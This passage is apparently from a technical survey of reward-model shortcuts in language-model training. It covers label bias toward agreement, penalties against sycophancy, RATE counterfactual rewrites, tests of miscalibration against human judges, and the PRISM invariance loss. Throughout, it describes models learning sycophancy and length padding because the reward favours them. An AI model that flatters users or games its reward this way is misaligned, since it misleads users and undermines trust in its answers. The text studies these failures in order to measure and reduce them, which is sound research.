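The live comparison was unlikely to catch the problem because it shared the bias of the training signal. Users who give flattering answers a thumbs-up will probably also prefer a flattering model. In response, OpenAI concluded that "personality and other behavioral issues should be launch blocking" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

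### When biased choices produce a biased reward

Shapira and colleagues, whose formula for how optimisation amplifies a feature appeared earlier, also worked out which choices by annotators make the reward favour agreement. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $y_1$ be an answer from the reference policy that endorses the belief and $y_0$ one that corrects it. Their measure of label bias is the average log-odds that annotators choose the endorsement:

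$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)}\right].$$

If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, each of these log-odds is the difference in reward between two responses. $B(x)$ is then the average reward of endorsements minus the average reward of corrections, and weak optimisation makes endorsement more common exactly when $B(x)$ is positive.

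Counting wins does not always show whether the reward favours endorsements or corrections. Suppose annotators compare one endorsement with ten corrections. They choose the endorsement 60 percent of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1 percent of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The endorsement wins 54 percent of all comparisons, yet $B(x)$ is about −0.09, so the reward favours corrections on average. Which side the reward favours therefore depends on the quality of the corrections in the data as well as the annotators' preference for agreement. This fits the difference Sharma and colleagues found between bare and helpful corrections.

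The measure also shows why balancing the opinions in a dataset doesn't help. Annotators can favour agreement with a left-wing user on one prompt and with a right-wing user on the next. $B(x)$ is positive for both prompts, so the reward model learns to reward agreement whatever the opinion.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT users who give thumbs-up ratings are rating answers to their own prompts, whereas the crowd-workers in the misconception experiment rated answers to prompts they had not written.

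To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 responses endorsing that answer and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made a separate policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Because the reward models favoured corrections on most prompts, an overall average would have hidden the prompts where they favoured endorsements.

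### The smallest penalty, and what it leaves behind

If an agreement detector $A(x,y)$ returns 1 for an endorsement and 0 for a correction, developers can subtract a penalty $\lambda(x)A(x,y)$ from the reward on prompts with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}.$$

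Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's endorsements, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. Suppose half the endorsements score 0 and half score 1, while every correction scores 0.5. Endorsements and corrections then have the same average reward, but at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty has to be about 0.43, because strong optimisation would otherwise concentrate on the highest-scoring endorsements. The resulting policy is the closest to the one the uncorrected reward would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference policy.

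The derivation assumes exact optimisation and a reliable detector. A real detector makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a cruder agreement penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

Even a perfect version would only bring agreement back to the reference policy's level, which may already be high. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The table gives the scores in percent before and after preference training. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

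| Benchmark | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers and used no preference pairs.

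These results count against preference labels as the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models. The labels may still be biased, since in all three model families the chosen answers activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did. Many of the examples used for fine-tuning also came from larger models that had been trained on preferences, so biased preferences may have influenced the small models that way.

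The origin of sycophancy also depends on its kind. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions. Every base model, trained only to predict text, shifted towards an answer that the prompt attributed to someone, and more so for a professor than for an unreliable source. Giving up an answer when the user merely objects was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. Later training includes fine-tuning on examples as well as on preferences, so this result does not establish that the preference labels are the cause.

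### A reward with a visible weight on sycophancy

In an ordinary reward model, a preference for agreement is spread over billions of parameters. Gaebler and colleagues built a reward in which it is a single number. They had a language model turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long document on how the model should behave, into 329 rubric items, each describing one behaviour and how to score it. Their experiments used 89 of these. The reward is a weighted sum of the scores,

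$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Gaebler and colleagues had three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) read the whole constitution and rank candidate answers by how well each followed it. The researchers then fitted a separate set of weights to each model's rankings, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model extended from pairs to longer lists.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. So the labels can reward sycophancy even when the labeller is an AI with written instructions against it, though only one of the three models clearly showed this. The fit estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings, and many of the behaviours overlap, so the sign of any one weight is weak evidence.

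Scoring sycophancy took more than reading the answer, because praise may be deserved. The grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, obtained a fresh answer from the same model and checked whether the substance had changed. One item, $g_{\text{toward}}$, measures movement towards what the user wanted to hear. Another, $g_{\text{away}}$, measures movement in the opposite direction, which Gaebler and colleagues call performative independence. The corrected reward penalises both:

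$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda s\,\big(g_{\text{toward}}+g_{\text{away}}\big),$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the original reward over the candidate answers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the second term, a model could earn a high reward by contradicting its users.

For each training prompt, Gaebler and colleagues selected the candidate with the highest corrected reward and fine-tuned the model on these selections. They then asked the model to rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A larger penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for arguments. With stronger penalties, the gap was smaller than in the existing models they tested, although some of it remained. Scores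 on tests of knowledge and instruction-following did not fall consistently as the penalty grew.

This is good evidence that the penalty removed the targeted behaviour, but the optimisation was mild. The method chose from a fixed pool of answers, so the model could not search for flattery that the grader would miss. The sycophancy test also did not check whether other shortcuts grew. They may well have, since Lamparth and colleagues found a statistical link between sycophancy and length in the answers of eight language models.

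Developers can also constrain the signs of the weights when they fit the reward. Desirable behaviours can then get only zero or positive weights, and undesirable ones only zero or negative weights, while the sizes still depend on the labels. This prevents a positive weight on sycophancy without anyone having to notice it first. Sycophancy may still go unpenalised, because its weight can be zero, and a bias towards agreement could still enter through a related item such as warmth. Gaebler and colleagues repeated the penalty experiment with constrained weights and got similar results.

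Gaebler and colleagues also tested the rubric against a label bias of known size. Policies had to recommend one of two jobs to a person whose name suggested a gender, and the researchers altered a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical job. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models became markedly more stereotyped, while those trained with the rubric changed little, even without sign constraints. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender but none that records which gender benefits, so it had little way to learn the stereotype. It does have an item for sycophancy, so biased labels could teach it to reward sycophancy, and the weight on that item needs checking.

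### How much agreement is too much

Penalising every agreeable or warm answer would overcorrect, because the user may be right, a good poem deserves praise, and someone describing a bereavement needs sympathy before advice. Gaebler and colleagues warn that training against praising language may discourage deserved praise without making the model's judgements more independent.

Their grader uses a workable standard for sycophancy, which ignores differences in tone, warmth and length but counts changes in the rating, verdict or recommendation. By this standard, a model may describe a poem's faults more gently to a nervous author than to a critic, but it should find the same faults.

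The line needs adjusting for factual questions, because a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and users who suggest one are right 80 percent of the time. If the user's errors are independent of the model's, a suggestion should shift the log-odds by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.4. A model that was 95 percent sure of the other answer should become about 83 percent sure and keep its answer. Confident answers should therefore survive objections that overturn less confident ones. Yao and colleagues found that when the user's objection named an alternative, most of the later checkpoints gave up confident and less confident answers about equally often, which looks more like compliance than learning from evidence.

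Comparing answers with and without the user's opinion also misses flattery that doesn't depend on that opinion. A model that calls every poem brilliant, for example, gives the same praise either way. Detecting this kind of flattery requires an outside standard. ELEPHANT, the benchmark behind the last row of the table above, has a separate test that uses one. The test takes posts from a Reddit forum whose readers judged the poster to be in the wrong and counts how often a model absolves the poster anyway.

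## Tests that separate a shortcut from a wanted quality

Correcting a reward model for length or agreement makes sense only if the model rewards these features more than they deserve. Preference pairs alone often can't show whether it does, because the features and the wanted quality tend to appear in the same answers.

### When the labels cannot decide

Suppose that in 800 of 1,000 preference pairs, the more accurate answer is also the longer one, and in the other 200 it is the shorter one. In the group of 800, annotators chose the more accurate, longer answer 720 times. They may have cared only about accuracy, only about length, or about some mixture of the two, and only their choices in the other 200 pairs can show which.

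If annotators chose the accurate answer over the longer one in 180 of the 200 pairs, they evidently followed accuracy. If they chose it in only 60, they mostly followed length. We can estimate both effects with a Bradley-Terry reward that gives $a$ points for being more accurate and $b$ points for being longer. The accurate answer's margin is $a+b$ in the 800 pairs where it is also longer and $a-b$ in the 200 where it is shorter, so the log-odds of choosing it in each group determine $a$ and $b$.

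| Accurate / longer answer chosen in the 200 pairs | Weight on accuracy, $a$ | Weight on length, $b$ | All choices matched by always picking the accurate answer | All choices matched by always picking the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 / 20 | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 74% |
| 60 / 140 | 0.67 | 1.52 | 78% | 86% |

Without the 200 pairs, the data determine only the sum $a+b$, which is 2.20. A reward that depends only on accuracy has the same loss as one that depends only on length, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't distinguish them. But the two rewards give different scores when a policy writes a short, accurate answer.

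A few conflicting pairs are not enough to estimate the length weight $b$ precisely. If 200 of 1,000 pairs conflict and split 180 to 20, the standard error of $b$ is about 0.13. If only 10 conflict and split 9 to 1, it is about 0.5, so a weight of 0 would be hard to distinguish from a weight of 1.

Even a clear split shows only what the annotators preferred. A 60 to 140 split could come from label bias or from some other merit of the longer answers, such as a useful explanation. Calling length a shortcut also requires knowing what makes an answer good.

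### The formal criterion

Lamparth and colleagues state this as a condition on the true reward $R$. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K$ be a list of measurable features of an answer, such as its accuracy, length and tone. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if, over the audit data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid x,\phi_1,\dots,\phi_K\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\mid x,(\phi_j)_{j\neq i}\big].$$

A feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if, once you know the prompt and all the other features, learning $\phi_i$ doesn't change how good you expect the answer to be. For example, length is spurious if longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones that are equally accurate, complete and clear.

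Whether a feature counts as relevant depends on which other features are on the list. If the list omits completeness, length becomes relevant because longer answers tend to contain more information, which Hu and colleagues call information mass. The result also depends on the audit data, since length may matter for tutorials but not for trivia questions.

Preference data lack two things that the criterion needs. The first is $R$ itself, since the pairs reflect only the reward that annotators acted on, which includes label bias. The second is enough variety that nearly every answer has a possible counterpart differing only in the feature $\phi_i$. When the other features completely determine $\phi_i$, learning it adds nothing, so it counts as spurious by default under the criterion. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of length and the number of exclamation marks, which can't vary independently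 because a very short answer has no room for many.

The criterion also classifies each feature as a whole. Length is partly informative, so it normally counts as relevant, even when a reward model gives it three times the weight it should.

### What the data would have to look like

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply causal inference to preference data in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They treat each comparison as an experiment in which the prompt and the two answers are the treatment and the annotator's choice is the outcome. They then list assumptions under which past choices are enough to infer what annotators would choose between answers they have never seen.

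One assumption is that the recorded label is the choice the annotator would make for that pair. Another, unconfoundedness, is that no hidden trait of the annotators influences both the texts they see and the choices they make. This second assumption easily fails when users write their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that jargon suits niche topics, when it actually suits experts.

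The textbook version of the theory also requires every possible treatment to have some chance of occurring, which is unrealistic for texts because almost none occurs twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace this with two weaker assumptions. The reward must depend on the text only through a limited set of features, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. The 1,000 pairs without any conflicts violate the second assumption. Real data nearly violate it too, because answers that are both complete and brief are rare.

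To test how much harm near-violations do, they used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each answer from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following, used it to label pairs of answers, and trained reward models on the texts and labels without the scores. They varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data, then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where the correlation was negative.

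| Correlation in the training data | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The ordinary test in the first row barely shows the problem, while the gap between the rows grows from 4.8 to 9.8 points. The models probably got the balance between the two features wrong. This is not a shortcut in the usual sense, because both features are wanted here. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third column is realistic.

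A second experiment removed the overlap entirely. The training data came from annotators who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, and each group judged only its own kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave the reward models each annotator's goal, then tested them on prompts paired with the other goal, using synthetic labels. All three models scored just under 55 percent, including two with architectures meant to handle this problem. Those two architectures helped once the training data contained some mismatched examples.

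These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that data from several sources may allow weaker ones. They mainly recommend varying the features deliberately instead of relying on whatever pairs are available.

### RATE: rewriting every answer twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) edits answers to vary a feature and checks how a reward model's score changes. The method needs no preference labels because it measures what the reward model responds to rather than what annotators like.

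The simplest alternative is to average the rewards of answers that have the feature and subtract the average for answers that lack it. Reber and colleagues call this the naive estimate. It credits the feature with the effect of everything that accompanies it. If negative film reviews contain more typos, a reward model that penalises typos will seem to penalise negativity. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

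$$\mathrm{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y(1))-R(x,y(0))\big],$$

where $R$ is now the reward model's score, and $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of one answer with and without the feature, identical in every other way.

Only one of the two versions exists, so a language model has to write the other. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to change the feature and nothing else, but it also corrected typos and tidied up the text. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore measures the tidying as well. Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, putting the feature back as it was, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the feature if $w=1$ and lacks it if $w=0$. The estimate for one answer is

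$$\delta=\begin{cases}R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ has the feature,}\\[2pt] R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big) & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

and RATE averages $\delta$ over all the answers.

One test used a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos to the reviews that started with one. One such review, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe", scored −7.6. GPT-4o's first rewrite began with "Great", had no typos, and scored −5.6. The second rewrite began with "It was great", also had no typos, and scored the same. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

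The cancellation rests on two assumptions. Divide everything about the answer other than the feature $w$ into $z$, which the rewriter never changes, and $\xi$, which it may change, such as typos and formatting. The first assumption is that $\xi$ has the same distribution after a rewrite whichever direction the rewrite goes. The second is that the reward is a sum, $f(x,w,z)+h(x,\xi)$. Both rewrites then have the same expected value of $h$, which drops out of the difference and leaves

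$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\mid x,z]=f(x,1,z)-f(x,0,z).$$

The original answer still has its own $\xi$, typos included, so $h$ doesn't cancel when it is one side of the comparison.

As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to it. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and measured the effect of length, which should again be about zero. They resampled the reviews so that a growing share of the long ones were positive. The naive estimate changed strongly with this correlation, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the RATE estimate did not change.

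For several of the top reward models on RewardBench, the naive estimate gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. The company NCSOFT had built one of these models to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the correction reduced length bias less than the naive estimate implied, and it may have introduced a penalty on complexity.

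The length problem remains. A rewriter that may change only the length can add little except padding, so a small effect means that padding adds little to the reward. The extra material in naturally long answers may still add a lot, deservedly or not. Optimisation also acts on correlations, whether or not the feature causes the reward, as the formula of Shapira and colleagues showed. A correlation within each prompt may therefore be more useful for predicting whether best-of-N will lengthen answers. RATE is better for finding out whether a policy could raise its score by adding words alone.

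RATE fails when the rewriter's side effects depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the rewriter adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one, and the reward model gives 0.5 points for bullets. RATE will then attribute those 0.5 points to length, and further rewriting won't help. Side effects can also fail to cancel if the reward is not a sum, for example if a typo lowers the score more in a formal answer than in a casual one. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under certain assumptions, but they don't claim that GPT-4o meets them. A shift in scores between the originals and the second rewrites reveals unintended changes. Resampling the data to strengthen a correlation, as in the test with long reviews, can then expose errors that don't cancel, because such errors can shift RATE's estimate. The overall quality of the rewrites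 remains a matter of judgement.

The feature being tested also depends on the instruction given to the rewriter. For example, asking for a more helpful answer tests a different feature from asking for a more helpful answer with additional information. Adding a feature to answers that lack it can also have a different effect from removing it from answers that have it, and a single average hides this difference.

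### Comparing the reward model with people

RATE measures only how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute, so a large effect is welcome if the attribute is accuracy and worrying if it is flattery. Less obvious cases need a second judgment of the same pairs.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, obtained one from human judges. They used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs of answers in which one version had more of a single feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature in pair $i$, and $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority does. The two measures are

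$$\text{skew}=\frac1N\sum_i m_i,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac1N\sum_i |m_i-h_i|.$$

Skew is how often the model prefers more of the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the majority's.

The models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases overall, but the rate varied widely by feature. Models preferred the version with a list in 89.5 percent of pairs, and people preferred it about as often, so the high rate is not in itself evidence of a severe bias. For four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs, preferences differed from people's in only about 15 percent of cases for lists, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

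Sycophancy shows why both measures are necessary. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6 percent of the pairs. Comparing the rates alone would have missed that the models and people often chose flattery on different pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4 percent of the time. In the rewritten pairs, where jargon was the main difference, its correlation with human choices was lower. Jargon in the training data may have come with expert content that people wanted, and lost its appeal without that content, as a shortcut would. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people notice a feature more when little else differs. Averaged over the five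 features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and at +0.36 with the choices of a reward model.

The human majority is an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so a reward model that copied them perfectly would have zero miscalibration and still reward flattery. Some of the disagreement must also be noise, because each pair received only three judgements and any percentage from 100 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points. The rewrites can also change more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of added length, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a convoluted one that also specifies 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so a person who rejects it may be objecting to its style rather than its length.

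Replacing the people with language models would be cheaper but would make the test unreliable, because language models can favor the shortcut themselves. The three proprietary models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 percent of the time.

### Finding features, and checking them on other data

RATE, paired judgements and Sharma and colleagues' regression can test only features that somebody has thought of in advance. Automatic discovery instead searches the preference data for descriptions that predict the choices. *What's In My Human Feedback?* by Rajiv Movva, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2026) presents a method that learns descriptions people can read. *Inverse Constitutional AI* by Arduin Findeis and colleagues (2025) compresses the choices in a dataset into written principles.

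Discovery can reveal a preference that nobody suspected, but it only finds correlations. If jargon and expertise predict the same choices equally well, the method can't show which of them annotators wanted. Searching widely also produces false positives. Among 1,000 features unrelated to the choices, about 50 will pass a significance test at the 5 percent level. A discovered feature should therefore predict choices in pairs that weren't used in the search before it goes through the other tests.

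Comparing datasets is a quick way to screen candidate shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues report that Findeis and colleagues found a principle of choosing neutrality over information. It matched 58.0 percent of the relevant human choices in PRISM, a preference dataset unrelated to Ye and colleagues' method of the same name. It matched only 40.8 percent in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, so the opposite principle would have matched 59.2 percent there. A reward model that learned from PRISM to favour neutrality would therefore do worse on the Arena data.

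A reversal like this is good evidence that people don't want the feature everywhere, but it doesn't prove that either group of annotators was wrong. People may want neutrality on a contested political question and find it a nuisance when they ask how to fix a printer, in which case the reward model should learn when to apply it. The lack of a reversal is weaker evidence that people do want a feature everywhere. Always choosing the longer answer beat chance on all three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, even though length is partly a shortcut.

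### Removing a feature by degrees

The remaining test starts from a correction that has made the policy worse. Either the correction was aimed at a real excess and went too far, or the credit it removed was deserved. Lamparth and colleagues propose to tell these apart by applying the correction at partial strength. Let $g$ be the reward model's reliance on feature $\phi$, meaning the coefficient of $\phi$ in the linear combination of the listed features that best fits the reward on the audit data. The partly corrected reward is

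$$r_c(x,y)=r(x,y)-c\,g\,\phi(x,y),\qquad 0<c<1.$$

One can train a separate policy against $r_c$ for each of several values of $c$, keeping $\beta$ fixed, and measure each policy's true quality. If some value of $c$ gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too strong and a weaker one will work. If none does, the correction probably removed useful signal.

In the earlier calculation with desirability ($D$), useful information ($I$) and padding ($P$), true quality was $D+I$, length was $I+P$, and the reward model scored answers by $D+w(I+P)$. A correction of strength $c$ multiplies $w$ by $1-c$. The table gives the share of pairs that the corrected reward misranks. In the first row, extra length is pure padding, so length is $P$ and true quality is $D$.

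| | $c=0$ | $c=0.25$ | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.75$ | $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length is pure padding, initial weight 1 | 25.0% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Length is half information, initial weight 1 | 19.6% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 18.6% | 25.0% |
| Length is half information, initial weight ½ | 16.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 21.4% | 25.0% |

In the second row, removing all of the reward for length is worse than no correction, but removing half of it helps. Testing only full removal would therefore wrongly suggest that length needs no correction. In the third row, every correction hurts because the reward model already rewarded length by the right amount. An improvement at some correction strength therefore shows that the model rewarded the feature too much, not that the feature is worthless.

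The test takes a lot of work, since it requires optimising a policy for every value of $c$ and finding a measure of true quality that doesn't share the reward model's faults. For questions with known answers, accuracy can be that measure.

A curve that only falls can also have other causes. Subtracting the length term usually changes the spread of the rewards, and a smaller spread has the same effect as a larger $\beta$. The policy may then be worse simply because the reward had less influence on its training, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling the corrected reward to its original spread. The policy may also have switched to a different shortcut, and detecting this requires measuring other features of its new answers. Published corrections rarely include a sweep over $c$ or these measurements, so when a correction lowers quality, readers usually can't tell why.

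## PRISM: how Ye et al. change reward-model training

ODIN and ALBM correct a reward model for length, and the rubric of Gaebler and colleagues corrects it for sycophancy. A developer worried about both has to combine separate methods, which may interfere with each other. Ye and colleagues designed PRISM (Preference-based Reward Invariance for Shortcut Mitigation) to handle multiple shortcuts with a single training loss. It is unrelated to the preference dataset called PRISM and to the reward model in *PRISM* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), which returns a probability distribution over scores instead of one number.

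PRISM starts from a theory of invariance that other researchers developed for image and speech recognition. The theory motivates two additions to the Bradley-Terry loss, one computed for each preference pair and one for each training batch. Both are simple to compute, but the theory supports them less well than it appears to in the derivation.

### Shortcut changes as group actions

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. Rotations of an image form a group because two rotations in a row make another rotation, every rotation has a reverse, and a rotation by zero degrees leaves the image unchanged. Applying a transformation $g$ to an object $y$ gives $gy$. The orbit of $y$ is the set of all objects that the group's transformations can turn it into, so the orbit of a photograph under rotation contains all its rotated copies.

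Ye and colleagues apply this idea to text. In their picture, an answer begins as what the person wanted, and shortcut operations then transform it by making it longer or shorter, or its tone more positive or more negative. These operations form the group $\mathcal G$. An ideal reward would be the same across the whole orbit:

$$r(x,gy)=r(x,y)\quad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G.$$

A padded answer would then get the same score as the plain one. The operations change the spurious features $z_s$ but not the wanted features $z_g$.

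### A kernel averaged over the group

A kernel $\kappa(y,y')$ is a function that measures how similar two objects are. A common choice, the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, equals 1 when the objects coincide and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. This kernel treats an upright photograph and its tilted copy as different objects. Haasdonk, Vossen and Burkhardt (2005), in *Invariance in Kernel Methods by Haar-Integration Kernels*, removed the difference by applying every transformation to both objects and averaging the results. For two answers to the same prompt, the averaged kernel is

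$$\mathcal K(y_w,y_l\mid x)=\int_{\mathcal G}\int_{\mathcal G}\kappa(gy_w,\,g'y_l\mid x)\,d\mu(g)\,d\mu(g').$$

Here $\mu$ is the Haar measure, which spreads the weight evenly over the group.

Suppose the objects are numbers, the group contains only "leave alone" and "flip the sign", and $\kappa(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2}$. The plain kernel gives 1 for the pair (2, 2) and almost 0 for (2, −2). The averaged kernel gives 0.5 for both, because it averages over the same four sign combinations each time. Transforming an object first only reorders the terms in the average. The averaged kernel still separates objects from different orbits, since it gives about 0.18 for (2, 1).

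Haasdonk and colleagues tested such kernels on 2,007 images of handwritten digits. Averaging over small shifts reduced the error rate from 4.5 to 3.2 percent, and averaging over small rotations reduced it to 3.9 percent at best. They kept the rotations small because a large rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Exact invariance requires averaging over the whole group, so averaging over only part of it gives approximate invariance.

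### Random features in place of the average

Computing the averaged kernel directly means making many transformed copies of every object. Mroueh, Voinea and Poggio (2015), in *Learning with Group Invariant Features*, found a cheaper way for objects that are vectors of length one. They draw random vectors $t$, called templates, and transform the templates instead of the data. For each object $y$ they record how the dot products with the transformed templates are distributed:

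$$\psi(y,t,\tau)=P_g\big(\langle y,gt\rangle\le\tau\big).$$

This is the share of transformations $g$ for which the dot product is at most $\tau$. The group is unitary, meaning that its transformations preserve dot products, so rotating the template one way is equivalent to rotating the object the other way. Replacing $y$ with $gy$ therefore leaves the distribution unchanged.

The feature map $\Phi(y)$ is a long list of these shares, estimated from a sample of transformations, for many templates and many thresholds $\tau$. Mroueh and colleagues prove that the inner product $\langle\Phi(y_w),\Phi(y_l)\rangle$ approximates a group-invariant kernel. In high dimensions it is also close to $1-d_{\mathcal G}(y_w,y_l)$, where

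$$d_{\mathcal G}(y_w,y_l)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}\int_{\mathcal G}\int_{\mathcal G}\|gy_w-g'y_l\|\,d\mu(g)\,d\mu(g')$$

is the average distance between the two orbits, up to a factor that depends on the dimension $d$. The error from sampling templates shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes about four times as many templates.

In one of their tests, a classifier had to detect whether a five-character string contained two given characters in any position. Reordering the string can't change the correct label, and the possible reorderings are easy to list. Ye and colleagues apply the kernel, the feature map and the result about orbit distances to answers written by language models, where it is not obvious which changes preserve the correct label or how to list them.

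### The loss that PRISM minimises

In practice, PRISM does not transform texts or sample templates. It measures a list of $m$ shortcut features for each answer and compares the two answers in a pair on each feature. The kernel used in training, equation 11 of the PRISM paper, is

$$\mathcal K_{\text{inv}}(y_w,y_l\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_j^2}{\omega_j^2}\right),\qquad \sum_{j=1}^m\alpha_j=1,\quad \alpha_j\ge 0.$$

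$\Phi_j(y,x)$ is now the value of shortcut feature $j$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, such as its length or a sycophancy score. $D_j$ is the distance between the chosen answer's value, $\Phi_j(y_w,x)$, and the rejected answer's value, $\Phi_j(y_l,x)$. The width $\omega_j$ sets how far apart the two answers must be on feature $j$ to count as dissimilar, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight of that feature in the total. If two answers have the same sycophancy score but differ in length by one width, and both features have weight ½, the kernel is $\tfrac12(1+e^{-1})\approx0.68$. The kernel is 1 for answers that match on every feature and close to 0 for answers far apart on all of them.

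The second addition, equation 12, works on a batch $\mathcal B$ of $b$ prompts with answers:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{global}}(\theta)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathcal B}(r_\theta,\Phi_j)}{s_{\mathcal B}(r_\theta)\,s_{\mathcal B}(\Phi_j)}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathcal B}$ and $s_{\mathcal B}$ are the covariance and standard deviation over the batch. The fraction is the Pearson correlation between the reward and feature $j$, so the whole term is a sum of squared correlations.

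The complete loss, equation 14, is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PRISM}}(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\Delta_{r_\theta}(y_w^{(i)},y_l^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})-\lambda_1\mathcal K_{\text{inv}}(y_w^{(i)},y_l^{(i)}\mid x^{(i)})\Big)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal R_{\text{global}}(\theta),$$

where $N$ is the number of preference pairs, $i$ numbers them, $\Delta_{r_\theta}=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$ is the margin, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The non-negative numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two additions. With both at zero, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss remains.

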